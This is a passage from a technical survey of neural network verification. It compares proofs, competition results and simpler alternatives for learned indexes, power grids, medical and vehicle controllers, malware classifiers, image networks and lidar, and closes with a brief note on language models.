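Together with one query below the first key and one above the last, these queries cover the whole domain. Each has only one input. A network with one input and a single layer of 1,000 neurons has at most 1,001 linear pieces, so a program can list them all and check both ends of each. Enumerating every key would also work for 32-bit keys, because there are 4.3 billion possible keys. For 64-bit keys, enumeration would take almost 600 years at a billion evaluations per second, but the number of linear pieces stays the same.

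If the network's output never falls as the key grows, the output for a key between two stored keys lies between the outputs for those two keys. So if the error is at most e at every stored key, it is at most e + 1 at every key in between. The developer can therefore prove once that the output never falls, and then test only the stored keys, one by one.

The NN4Sys benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues include in the 2026 competition, has two networks for learned indexes. Its queries list many pairs of key ranges and permitted positions. On the 24 queries that appear to concern these indexes, the slowest proof took Vibecheck 12 seconds and PyRAT 33.

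These proofs become invalid as soon as the data change. Inserting one record at the start of the list moves every later record by one position, so the error bound may no longer hold. A learned index therefore suits data that rarely change, unless the developer is willing to retrain it and verify it again after each batch of updates.

The proof also isn't needed for correctness, only to guarantee speed, because a short program can correct the network's mistakes. The program compares the key at the predicted position with the one being looked up, then moves 1, 2, 4, 8 and more places in the right direction until it has passed that key. Then it searches the last interval by halving. If the prediction is off by a million places, the search takes about 40 comparisons and the result is still correct.

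Even the speed guarantee doesn't require a neural network. The PGM-index, which Ferragina and Vinciguerra published in 2020, approximates the keys' positions with straight line segments and starts a new segment whenever the error would exceed a chosen limit, so the limit holds for every stored key. An engineer who needs a guarantee has little reason to verify a network for this task.

### Query planning, video streaming and congestion control

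NN4Sys also contains four networks for cardinality estimation, which means predicting how many rows of a database match a query. The database uses the estimate to decide, for example, which of two tables to search first. A poor estimate makes the query slow but doesn't change its result.

Some properties check that the estimate stays within given limits, and others check its direction. For instance, at least as many products cost less than 200 euros as cost less than 100, so the estimate for the higher price must not be lower. In symbols:

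for all x, x′: if x ≤ x′, then N(x) ≤ N(x′)

This compares two outputs of one network, so the verifier has to work on two copies of the network at once. That doubles the number of inputs, although many may be fixed or equal in both copies.

The other five NN4Sys networks choose the quality of the next few seconds of a video, a task called adaptive bitrate selection. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 of the benchmark's queries, Vibecheck 184, PyRAT 163 and NeuralSAT 121. No tool found a counterexample to any query, so the results would be unlikely to reveal a false proof.

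For video, the conventional alternative is a rule based on the buffer, the amount of video the player has downloaded but not yet played. The player might choose the lowest quality when the buffer holds less than 5 seconds, the highest when it holds more than 15, and something in between otherwise. Reading this rule is enough to confirm that it never selects the highest quality when the buffer is nearly empty. In 2020, researchers at Stanford University reported a randomised trial on a live streaming service in which more sophisticated methods, including a neural network trained in simulation, struggled to beat such a rule. Their own learned method, trained on data from the same service, did better. An operator may therefore have good reason to use a network, but only if it has been shown to outperform the simple rule in practice.

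Congestion control decides how fast a computer sends data over a network connection. The important requirements concern sequences of decisions. For example, a controller should not keep sending at its lowest rate while the connection is free. In 2021, Eliyahu, Kazak, Katz and Schapira presented whiRL, a tool for checking such requirements. It combines a neural network verifier with model checking, a technique that searches the possible sequences of states for a forbidden one. They applied it to congestion control, video streaming and job scheduling, proved that some requirements held and found violations of others.

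Aurora, a learned congestion controller, becomes harder to verify as a question covers more decisions. It receives three measurements from each of the last ten time intervals, or 30 inputs. Each further decision adds three new measurements, so a question about five decisions involves 42 inputs and five copies of the network. An engineer also has to specify which measurements can follow one another. No precise model of the internet exists, so the specification has to allow a wide range of conditions, including some that the real internet can't produce. A proof covers all of these conditions, but a counterexample may describe traffic that would never occur.

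Writing the properties is difficult too, because few people can say exactly how a congestion controller should react to 30 numbers. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) proposes deriving specifications from the conventional algorithms that the networks replace. This is sensible where such an algorithm has worked well for years. But a network that always matches the old algorithm is no improvement, so the specification must allow better decisions, and an engineer still has to judge how far the network may depart from the algorithm.

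### Power grids

Grid operators regularly have to decide how much each power station should produce. The optimal power flow problem asks for the cheapest choice that meets demand without overloading generators or lines. Its linear version, known as DC optimal power flow, treats voltages as constant. Written out, it minimises the total cost of generation under three kinds of constraints:

- at each bus (a connection point in the grid), production minus demand equals the power flowing out;
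- each line carries no more than its limit;
- each generator stays between its minimum and maximum output.

Conventional solvers find the exact answer, but operators may have to solve the problem for thousands of scenarios because wind, sunshine and demand are uncertain. A neural network that predicts the answer from the demands can be a hundred times faster, but its prediction isn't guaranteed to stay within the limits.

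Consider a grid with two generators and a total demand d between 0 and 150 megawatts. The cheaper generator can produce at most 100 megawatts, so its best output is

p = d − ReLU(d − 100)

A single ReLU neuron can represent the exact solution. Suppose training gives a slightly wrong one, p = d − 0.95·ReLU(d − 100). The prediction is exact for demand up to 100 megawatts, but it exceeds the generator's limit by 1 megawatt at a demand of 120 and by 2.5 at 150. If the highest demand in the test data is 120, the largest violation found in testing will be 1 megawatt.

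In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) measured this gap on grids of up to 300 buses. They expressed the neural network as a mixed-integer linear program and used a solver to search a whole domain of loads, not just neighbourhoods of recorded ones, for the load that causes the largest violation. The largest violation in the domain was up to ten times as large as the largest in the data. It occurred at the edge of the domain, as in the example, and training on a wider domain than the one they verified reduced it.

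This is one of the few whole-domain proofs for a network with many inputs. It is possible because the solver splits on neurons instead of inputs, and Venzke and colleagues kept the number of these splits low. They set many weights to zero during training, tightened each neuron's limits in several rounds, and fixed the state of every neuron that had the same state on all training and test samples.

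The last of these steps can cause the solver to miss violations, because a neuron that is inactive on every sample can still become active at some other load. At that load, the program with the fixed state no longer describes the network. The guarantee is exact only if computed bounds confirm the fixed states, or if the engineer builds the same simplification into the deployed network. The proof also assumes that the grid's layout stays the same. If a line fails, the power takes other routes, and the operator needs a new proof.

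Training can reduce a network's worst-case violations. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) describes networks penalised during training for exceeding a generator's limits. This reduced the worst-case violation of those limits by at least 25%, and penalties that grow faster with the size of the violation reduced it by at least another 20%. With squared penalties, the networks' solutions could still cost up to 6% more than the best solution for a grid with 39 buses, 9% more for one with 118 and 45% more for one with 162.

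The ml4acopf benchmark covers the full alternating-current problem, in which voltages vary and the equations contain sines and cosines. Its networks receive two numbers per load, for active and reactive power, so the 22 to 402 inputs correspond to 11 to 201 loads. The queries check whether violations of the power balance and of the line, generator and voltage limits stay within a tolerance.

Unlike the proofs by Venzke and colleagues, these queries are local. Each covers changes around a load profile with a known valid solution. According to Ladner and colleagues, these changes do not exactly match physical laws, so some loads in the input set might never occur. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 queries, compared with 40 for PyRAT and 17 for SuperSimple. One proof took α,β-CROWN 308 seconds and Vibecheck 14, so it is worth trying more than one tool before concluding that a query is too hard.

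Grid operators have an alternative to both kinds of proof, because a solution is much easier to check than to find. For the linear problem, a program can calculate the line flows from the predicted production with one matrix multiplication and compare them with the limits. If the prediction fails this check, the operator runs the conventional solver. Suppose the neural network needs 1 unit of time and the solver needs 100. If 1% of the predictions fail, the average is 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 2 units, which is 50 times faster than using the solver alone. A worst-case proof is useful mainly for planning, because it bounds how bad an unchecked answer could be.

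### Aircraft maintenance

*Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), the report by Collins Aerospace and EASA introduced in the previous section, describes Collins networks that estimate the remaining life of mechanical components such as bearings or pumps. With these estimates, airlines could replace components when they are worn instead of at fixed intervals. Each network receives readings from many sensors over a period of time, and 20 sensors read at 20 moments already give 400 inputs.

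Two of the three types of queries are local. The robustness queries change recorded readings by 5% to 40%, and the monotonicity queries, which check that the estimate moves in the right direction, change them by 5% to 20%. The third type, "if-then" queries, can cover much more of the domain because they set an expected range for the estimate over whole ranges of inputs. They would cover the whole domain if their input ranges together included every reading the aircraft can produce. The published queries do not do this, and 400 inputs are far too many to cover with a grid.

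Ladner and colleagues also mention a more demanding application of the benchmark, in which pilots use the network to monitor the health of components during flight. Local proofs would be a much weaker basis for decisions in the air than for maintenance on the ground, because a pilot has less time to question the network's estimate.

If one measurement tracks wear well, a simpler calculation may be enough. Suppose a bearing's vibration is 4 millimetres per second and rises by 0.05 per flight, and the limit is 7. The bearing then has (7 − 4)/0.05 = 60 flights left. By this formula, more vibration or faster wear always means a shorter life. Neural networks become more useful when wear shows only in the combined pattern of many sensors, but whole-domain proofs also become hard in that case.

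### Medicine

Some medical networks use only a few laboratory values or other measurements per patient. *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* (Naseer, Hasan and Shafique, 2023) verifies small networks trained on healthcare data. It uses model checking, which treats each possible disturbance of the inputs as a separate state.

The number of states limits this method. If each input can be off by up to 10% either way in steps of 1%, it has 21 possible values. Five inputs then have about 4 million combinations, and 20 inputs have about 3 × 10²⁶. Naseer and colleagues reduced the problem by simplifying the states and dividing the inputs into smaller ranges. Their new version was up to 8,000 times faster than their first and could handle networks with about 80 times as many parameters.

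Most of the properties they examined are local, but in combination can reveal a systematic fault. One concerns whether some classes withstand the same noise better than others. Suppose a measurement error of 5% never changes a diagnosis of "healthy" but often changes "ill" to "healthy". The network would then tend to miss sick patients whenever measurements are slightly off, perhaps because the training data contained many more healthy people. This might not show in ordinary accuracy figures, because most test patients would be healthy as well.

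Insulin dosing has stricter requirements, because a network's mistake can directly harm the patient. Some experimental systems use a network to predict blood glucose from recent glucose readings and insulin doses. A basic physiological requirement is that more insulin must not raise the prediction. With g for the glucose readings and i for the insulin doses, this means:

for all g, i, i′: if i ≤ i′, then N(g, i′) ≤ N(g, i)

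Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton checked this requirement in 2020 on networks trained with data from people with type 1 diabetes. Networks with standard training violated it even though their predictions were accurate. A plausible reason is that patients take insulin with meals, which raise glucose, so a network may learn to predict a rise after insulin. A controller that relied on such a prediction might give more insulin to someone whose glucose is already low. The researchers also found a way to train networks that meet the requirement with little loss of accuracy.

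The requirement covers only the prediction. To show that a patient's glucose stays in a safe range, an engineer would have to verify the closed loop of controller and body. Insulin acts for hours, meals are unpredictable, and the same dose affects different people differently. The model of the patient is therefore much less certain than the equations of motion for an aircraft.

Neural insulin controllers have reached clinical trials. In 2024, Kovatchev and colleagues published a small crossover trial in which a network trained to imitate a conventional predictive controller kept glucose in range about as well as the original. But no approved insulin controller seems to have been supported by a proof about a neural network. The first automated system that the US Food and Drug Administration approved, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G in 2016, used a conventional control formula.

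A few lines of ordinary code can also limit every dose and stop insulin delivery when the measured glucose is too low. A reviewer can confirm that these rules hold for all possible network outputs by reading the code, without analyzing the network. The rules prevent the worst single mistakes, but glucose can still drop dangerously because insulin given earlier continues to act.

### Cruise control, drones and docking

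The scenario that Sasaki and colleagues describe for the cruise control benchmark in the closed-loop competition hardly tests the controller, although the benchmark looks close to a real product. One car follows another, the leading car brakes, and the network must keep a distance of at least 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel.

At the start, the cars are at least 79 metres apart. The leading car travels at 32 metres per second or slightly more and slows by about 2 metres per second each second. If the following car stays at 30.2 metres per second, it covers 151 metres in five seconds, while the leading car covers about 139. The gap shrinks to roughly 67 metres, but the required distance is 10 + 1.4 × 30.2, or about 52 metres. A controller that never brakes would therefore satisfy the property with about 15 metres to spare. To violate it, the controller would have to speed up, for example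 by 1 metre per second squared for the whole five seconds.

The proof rules out this kind of error, but a car on a dry road can brake at about 8 metres per second squared, four times as hard as in the benchmark. If the leading car braked that hard, it would stop after 64 metres, and the following car would hit it within five seconds unless it braked too. A useful property would cover hard braking, a range of speeds and gaps, sensor errors, and cars that cut in from another lane.

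For the basic requirement not to hit the car ahead, there is a simple rule that covers all speeds. Let v be the car's own speed, w the speed of the leading car, τ the reaction time, b the car's own braking rate and B the strongest braking rate of the leading car, with b no greater than B. The car must start braking before the gap falls to

vτ + v²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

The formula subtracts the leading car's stopping distance from the follower's own. Because the leading car brakes at least as hard, the gap may grow at first, but once it starts to shrink it doesn't grow again. The gap is therefore smallest at the start or the end, and it is positive at both if the car obeys the rule. If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, with τ = 0.5 seconds, b = 6 and B = 8, the rule requires a gap of 34 metres. These few lines of algebra prove the rule for the whole domain, but the proof depends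 on correct values for the brakes and on accurate sensors.

The neural network competition also includes 50 single-answer queries about a cruise controller. α,β-CROWN reported 34 as proved and 16 as refuted, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 as refuted. α,β-CROWN therefore reported a proof of at least one property that another tool reported as refuted. The organisers accepted both answers, as the 2026 rules allow in borderline cases. In a real assurance case, the engineer would need to know which answer is right, or choose a limit with more margin.

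In the quadrotor benchmark, the controller has to bring the drone to within 0.06 of an altitude of 1 and keep it there. Unlike a real flight, the verified model has no wind or motor delay, and the network receives exact values for all 12 state variables. The network also updates its commands only ten times a second, whereas drones typically correct their attitude hundreds of times a second. At 500 updates per second, the benchmark's five seconds would take 2,500 control steps instead of 50, and CartPole is already hard for most tools at 500 steps.

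The docking benchmark covers only 40 seconds of the approach, which is too short for the spacecraft to reach its target. The spacecraft starts at least 99 metres away, and the property limits its speed to 0.2 metres per second plus a small amount that grows with distance. Within this limit, it can travel at most about 20 metres in 40 seconds and would need at least 340 seconds to arrive. A complete proof of this benchmark would therefore leave out about the last 80 metres, which include the most dangerous part of the approach.

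The verified docking network also differs from the usual training setup because its developers replaced the hard limit on the thrusters with a smooth function. Such a change is legitimate if the spacecraft then uses the changed network, but a proof for the smooth version guarantees nothing about a controller with the hard limit.

Conventional controllers exist for many of these tasks. The docking benchmark's equations of motion are linear, so with a linear controller each new state would be a fixed matrix times the old one. A verification tool could then track a box of starting states with no error except rounding. Only the thruster limits and the curved speed limit would need extra work.

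Several networks in the competition imitate an existing controller. The car-like robot's network learned from a predictive controller, and the attitude network from a known nonlinear one. If the original can run on the vehicle's computer, replacing it with a network introduces an approximation error and requires another proof. A network makes sense mainly when the original is too slow, as with predictive controllers that solve an optimisation problem at every step.

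### Malware and other classifiers of listed features

Many classifiers work on a list of features, such as the answers in a loan application or the properties of a computer file. With few features, an engineer may be able to check every possible input. Thirty yes-or-no features have about 1.1 billion combinations, which a small network can process in about 18 minutes at a million evaluations per second. Counting network inputs can overstate the number of cases to check. Ten questions with five possible answers each often become 50 yes-or-no inputs, which would allow about 10¹⁵ combinations. But exactly one answer per question is "yes", so fewer than 10 million combinations are valid.

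Four thousand yes-or-no features allow about 10¹²⁰⁴ combinations. Yet even SuperSimple settled nearly all of the competition's malware queries, which have about as many inputs. These queries appear to concern small changes to given samples, which leave most neurons stable.

Such proofs offer limited protection because an attacker does not have to make small changes. Someone hiding a malicious program can add large amounts of harmless code or data to it, which may change hundreds of features by large amounts while the program still does the same damage. It would be more useful to prove that adding content never makes a file look less suspicious. This has to hold for every file, so it is a whole-domain property with thousands of inputs.

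A verifier might never finish this proof for an ordinary network. But developers can choose a network for which it is trivial. Let each feature count something that a file contains, and let the suspicion score be

N(x) = w₁·ReLU(v₁·x + b₁) + … + wₘ·ReLU(vₘ·x + bₘ)

where v₁·x is a weighted sum of all features. If none of the weights in w and v is negative, raising a feature can only raise each sum or leave it unchanged. ReLU preserves the order, and so does the final sum, so the score never falls. The proof consists of checking the sign of every weight, which takes a fraction of a second for a million parameters. The same method works for row counts in databases and, with the sign reversed for insulin, for glucose prediction.

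Incer and colleagues proposed classifiers of this kind for malware in 2018, and Microsoft reported in 2019 that it was using them in its Defender security software. The restriction prevents the classifier from treating any feature as evidence that a file is harmless, so it will usually miss more malware or raise more false alarms than an unrestricted one. Attackers who can remove or disguise suspicious features can still evade it, because the guarantee covers only additions.

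## Cameras and lidar

Most research on neural network verification uses networks that classify pictures, but proofs about these networks cover far less than proofs about networks used for collision avoidance or databases. A picture has thousands of pixel values, and nobody has a formula that specifies which pictures show a pedestrian. Lidar, which measures distances with lasers, is an intermediate case because it also produces many numbers, but an engineer can calculate what they should be in a corridor with known walls.

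### What a robustness proof covers

The usual property for pictures is local robustness. Let p be a stored picture of class c, ε the largest permitted change and Nⱼ(x) the network's score for class j:

for all x: if |xᵢ − pᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, then N꜀(x) > Nⱼ(x) for every class j other than c

As the first section showed for handwritten digits, such a proof covers almost none of the possible pictures. Suppose the proof holds if each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, changes by at most 2. A pedestrian in a dark coat (pixel value 60) stands in front of a light wall (200). If the pedestrian moves sideways by one pixel, the values along the edge of the coat change by 140, which is 70 times the limit, so a proof for one video frame doesn't cover the next.

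Proving robustness around more pictures doesn't solve this. Suppose pictures of pedestrians varied in only 20 ways, such as position, size, posture, clothing and lighting, and ten neighbourhoods were enough to cover each way. Covering every combination would take 10²⁰ queries, or about 3 trillion years at one second per query.

Even with unlimited computing time, a useful detector would leave some pictures for which no robustness proof can succeed. The class stays the same within each proved neighbourhood, so two neighbourhoods that overlap or touch must have the same class. If such neighbourhoods covered all possible pictures, they would connect every picture to every other, and the network would have to give them all the same class. The engineer would therefore have to show that no real pedestrian ever looks like one of the unprovable pictures, which again requires a formula for pedestrians.

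Robustness also doesn't mean the answer is right. A network may robustly mistake a pedestrian for a lamp post. A person has labeled each stored picture with its correct class, but nobody does this for new pictures from a moving car.

### Certified training and its timeouts

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. With ordinary training, this share is usually close to zero for all but the smallest changes. Certified training raises it by including bounds in the quantity that training minimises. One such method, MTL-IBP, minimises

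(1 − t)·A + t·B

Here A is the error on the worst changed picture that a quick attack finds, B is the error calculated from interval bounds over the whole neighbourhood, and t is a weight between 0 and 1. A can underestimate the worst-case error because the attack can miss the worst picture, while B overestimates it because interval bounds are loose. A larger t makes the network easier to verify but usually less accurate.

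Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained this way. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test pictures per network, which makes up the 60,000 queries mentioned in earlier sections. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are standard collections of small colour pictures, with 10 and 200 classes respectively. The last column counts the timeouts as robust, which gives the highest value the certified accuracy could reach.

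| Pictures and permitted change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 (6.58%) | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 (14.33%) | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 (1.34%) | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 (1.32%) | 35.92% |
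| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 (2.36%) | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 (4.01%) | 32.36% |

In total, 2,994 queries (4.99%) timed out. Because of these timeouts, it is unclear which network is more robust to changes of 2/255. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but it could be more robust if most of its 1,433 unresolved queries are true. α,β-CROWN used almost 17 days of computing time on those queries.

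These networks are also much less accurate on ordinary pictures. Classifiers trained without provability in mind misclassify fewer than 5% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures. The two networks trained for changes of 8/255, which is about 3% of the brightness range and hardly visible, misclassify more than 40% of the same pictures even when they are unchanged. That error rate is too high for a pedestrian detector in a car, even one with robustness proofs.

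### Larger networks and more pixels

The 2026 competition included several other picture benchmarks. The table shows how many queries each tool proved and refuted:

| Benchmark | Pixel values | Queries | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 3,072 | 200 | 127 / 33 | 125 / 33 | 88 / 31 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 9,408 | 200 | 139 / 38 | 139 / 39 | 75 / 35 |
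| VGG16 classifier | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 15 / 0 |
| YOLO object detector | 8,112 | 72 | 66 / 0 | 64 / 0 | 50 / 0 |
| Indoor robot camera (MetaRoom) | 5,376 | 100 | 93 / 6 | 93 / 6 | 93 / 5 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 / 36 | 0 / 22 | 0 / 1 |

The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and 17 to 19 convolutional layers. The larger CIFAR-100 network is almost identical to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The proposers had removed the images that a quick bound could already prove, so the share of proved queries is not a certified accuracy.

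α,β-CROWN took between 20 and 60 seconds for many of the TinyImageNet proofs. To check every frame from a camera that records 30 per second, a car would need proofs about a thousand times faster. Faster certifiers exist for specially trained networks, but they too show only that an answer is stable.

The queries about VGG16, the network with 138 million parameters, cover changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN took between 9 and 26 seconds for 15 of the 18 queries. The other three took between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds, close to the limit of about 20 minutes. Vibecheck proved one of those three, and PyRAT proved none. A verifier is barely necessary for the easiest queries, because a single colour pixel has 16.8 million possible values, and a computer could try them all in under five hours at 1,000 pictures per second.

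YOLO is a family of networks that find objects in a picture and draw boxes around them. The benchmark keeps YOLOv2's output format but replaces most of the network with a much smaller one. It also shrinks the picture from YOLOv2's usual 416 by 416 pixels to 52 by 52, which is 1/64 as many pixels. A pedestrian 80 pixels tall in the normal picture would be 10 pixels tall here.

The detector proposes 845 boxes per picture. The property requires that, for every permitted change to the picture, at least one box still reports the original object with sufficient confidence. If the property holds, none of these changes can make the detector miss the object, but they could still produce extra boxes around objects that don't exist, which could make a car brake for no reason.

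Each MetaRoom query covers only a camera movement of at most a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of at most 0.00025 degrees. Covering one metre of movement would take 50,000 such queries. If the camera could also face any direction, the total would be 36 billion queries, which would take about 1,100 years at one second each. The separate limits for every pixel value, described in the first section, may be one reason the steps are so small.

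No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks. The proposers used three networks that restrict most weights to +1 or −1 so that they can run on small devices. They chose three pictures for each network and let every pixel value change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 levels. The individual results imply that altering pixels by at most 3 levels can change the class assigned to eight of the nine pictures, and that altering them by at most 5 levels can change the class of the ninth. Yet the best of these networks classifies 96% of the German test signs correctly.

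Another network in the competition takes 1.2 million input values, the number in a 640 by 640 pixel colour image. Four tools refuted all six of its queries, so the benchmark shows that tools can find faults in a network with inputs this large, but it has no example of a tool proving a property.

Time limits matter less for smaller networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a search for small parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour. The search used α,β-CROWN with a limit of 45 seconds per query. For networks that classify digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10 images, 1% to 1.6% of cases timed out, compared with 5% for a network that guides a taxiing aircraft. The aircraft queries ran without a graphics processor, which may explain the higher rate.

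### Replacing the camera with a generator

Joining a picture generator to the network that reads its pictures leaves only the generator's few inputs to vary, as in the vehicle benchmark from the first section. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to a small aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second.

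A camera on the wing supplies a picture of the runway, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. From these 128 values, the network estimates the distance p from the centre line in metres and the heading error θ in degrees. The aircraft then steers by the angle

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

The researchers trained the generator on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator, against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell the generator's pictures from the simulator's. The generator receives p, θ and two other numbers that account for further differences between pictures, such as which part of the dashed centre line is visible. Its original architecture was unsuitable for most verifiers, so the researchers trained a plain ReLU network with four layers of 256 neurons to imitate it.

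The proof divides the ranges of p and θ into 128 parts each, giving 16,384 cells. In each cell, a branch-and-bound search with zonotopes finds the smallest and largest steering angles over all values of the two extra numbers. The proof then follows the cells through the equations of motion, much as Julian and Kochenderfer did for collision avoidance. An aircraft that starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. For some positions near the edge, with the aircraft pointing outwards, the calculation could not rule out that it leaves the runway, probably because it can't turn in time.

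This proof covers only the pictures that the generator can produce. To measure how close these are to the simulator's pictures, Sydney Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the generated picture nearest to each training picture. They considered exact matches unlikely, so the proof may not cover the pictures used for training. On their scale, a distance of 1 means that one pixel switches from black to white, or that all 128 pixels change by about 9%. Adding that much noise to every generated picture would help close the gap, but the proof would again have to handle 128 varying inputs.

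The engineer also has to decide which generated pictures the proof should cover. The researchers noticed faulty pictures when the extra numbers were close to −1 or 1, so they limited those numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8. This is reasonable if no camera would produce the excluded pictures, but only a comparison with real data can support that assumption. All the training pictures came from 200 metres of one simulated runway, so the proof doesn't extend to other weather or times of day.

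The joined network became the LinearizeNN benchmark, with four effective inputs. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes closed-loop verification in which simple linear functions, each with an error allowance, stand in for the controller. The benchmark checks whether the allowances are large enough. Let A and b define one linear function, and let l and u be the limits of its error:

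for all x in the region: Ax + b + l ≤ N(x) ≤ Ax + b + u

Nine tools settled all 60 queries, proving 59 and refuting one. An engineer could widen the allowance in the region where the query failed and try again.

In the vehicle benchmark, cGAN, α,β-CROWN refuted 12 of the 21 queries. A counterexample may mean that the generator drew the vehicle at the wrong distance, not that the distance estimate is wrong. The generator's discriminator estimates the distance, so even the proofs don't apply to a camera system that a car would use.

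### Allowing for perception errors

An engineer can instead leave the pictures out of the proof entirely. Suppose the taxiing network's estimates are wrong by at most E metres and F degrees. The steering rule becomes

φ = −0.74(p + e) − 0.44(θ + f), with −E ≤ e ≤ E and −F ≤ f ≤ F

The property to verify is then that the aircraft stays on the runway for every sequence of errors within these limits. Only two state variables and two errors vary at each step, regardless of the camera's resolution or the network's size.

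With E = 0.5 and F = 2, the errors shift the steering angle by at most 0.74 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 2 = 1.25 degrees. For small angles and continuous steering, the equations of motion are linear, so we can calculate that an aircraft that starts on the centre line, pointing along it, never moves more than about 1.7 metres away, even if the errors change at the worst possible moments. The runway's edges are 10 metres from the centre, so the controller could tolerate considerably larger errors.

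The proof doesn't show that the network stays within E and F, so the engineer has to measure this on pictures with known positions. As in the earlier conformance testing example, 3,000 independent pictures without an exception give 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 exceed the limits. But a camera that takes ten pictures per second takes 6,000 during ten minutes of taxiing, so about six of them could still exceed the limits.

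Errors also tend to come in groups. A shadow that confuses the network in one picture will probably still be there in the next fifty, and a long series of errors in the same direction is much more dangerous than a single error. Because pictures from the same run are not independent, the engineer needs many separate runs at different times and in different weather. Even then, the measured limits apply only to conditions like those in the test.

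In 2023, Păsăreanu and colleagues analyzed a network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's position, using measured error rates instead of fixed error limits. They counted how often the network gave each estimate for each true position, and a model checker used these counts to calculate the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway. This method doesn't assume that large errors never happen, but its result is a probability that depends on the test images.

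A generator lets the engineer prove something about the actual network, but real pictures may not resemble the generated ones. If the engineer assumes error limits instead, the closed-loop proof holds for any camera and network that stay within them, but only measurements support the claim that the actual network does. Error limits are more practical when the network is too large for a verifier.

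### A racing car with lidar

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tried to verify a small racing car that drives through corridors using only lidar. Its sensor sends out 1,081 rays over 270 degrees and measures the distance to the first obstacle along each. The walls are straight and the corners are right angles, so each reading follows from the car's position and heading. For a wall at distance d and a ray at an angle a from the shortest line to it, the reading is

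d/cos(a)

This formula supplies the description of realistic inputs that cameras lack, so lidar is much easier to specify. It still complicates the proof. With the wall half a metre away, a ray at 80 degrees measures 2.88 metres and a ray at 81 degrees measures 3.20, so an uncertainty of one degree in the car's heading makes this reading uncertain by 32 centimetres. Near a corner, a ray may also hit either of two walls, and the verifier has to check each case separately.

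The property requires the car to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, or 70 control steps, which takes it around one corner. The car starts anywhere within a 20-centimetre range across the corridor. The verifier, Verisig, divided this range into slices of 0.5 or 0.2 centimetres and followed each with Taylor models. All the controllers had two hidden layers:

| Rays | Neurons per layer | Controllers verified | Average time per slice |
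|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 64 | 5 of 6 | 1.1 to 2.4 hours |
| 21 | 128 | 2 of 6 | 1.0 to 1.7 hours |
| 41 | 64 | 98 of 100 slices of one controller | 3.3 hours |
| 41 | 128 | 0 of 1 | – |
| 61 | 64 or 128 | 0 of 2 | – |

A complete proof for 21 rays took between 42 and 115 hours of computing time, although the slices could run in parallel on an 80-core machine. With 41 rays, two slices had not finished after 24 hours, so that proof has gaps. The network took only about 10% of the time and the model of the car and its lidar took the rest, so a faster network verifier alone would not have helped much. Tools have improved since then, but the closed-loop competition of 2026 still had no controller with more than 12 inputs.

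Ivanov and colleagues covered most of the reflective surfaces in the corridor, then ran the twelve controllers with 21 rays on the real car, ten times each. The seven verified controllers avoided the walls in 64 of 70 runs (91%), and the five unverified ones in 45 of 50 (90%). The researchers regard the proofs as strongly correlated with safe driving under these conditions, but the unverified controllers did about as well.

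With the surfaces uncovered, the verified controllers were safe in 47 of 70 runs and the unverified ones in 29 of 50. One verified controller crashed in all ten runs and another in eight. The training method mattered more than the proof. The six controllers trained with the TD3 algorithm were safe in 54 of 60 runs, compared with 22 of 60 for those trained with the older DDPG. Both of the verified controllers that kept crashing had needed the narrower slices in their proofs, an early sign that they might be more sensitive to small changes in their inputs.

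The crashes happened because a shiny surface can deflect a ray, and the sensor reports no obstacle in that direction. The formula for the readings doesn't account for deflected rays. The researchers produced similar crashes in simulation by removing five rays near the corner, but they could not train a controller to handle the missing rays.

Including this fault in the property would take a lot of computation. There are 20,349 ways to choose 5 of 21 rays. If the same five were missing for the whole run, checking every choice for one of the faster TD3 controllers, at about 50 hours each, would take more than a century on one core, or about a year and a half on the 80-core machine. In reality, different rays can fail at each step. The verifier could cover all these cases by letting every reading lie anywhere between the true distance and the maximum of 5 metres, but that would include the case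 where all the rays are missing and no controller could find the walls.

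## Language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token. An exhaustive proof about one would have to cover every text a user can enter. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Checking every prompt is practical only for prompts too short to be useful. At a million prompts per second, checking all two-token prompts would take less than three hours, but three-token prompts would take 32 years and four-token prompts about 3 million years.

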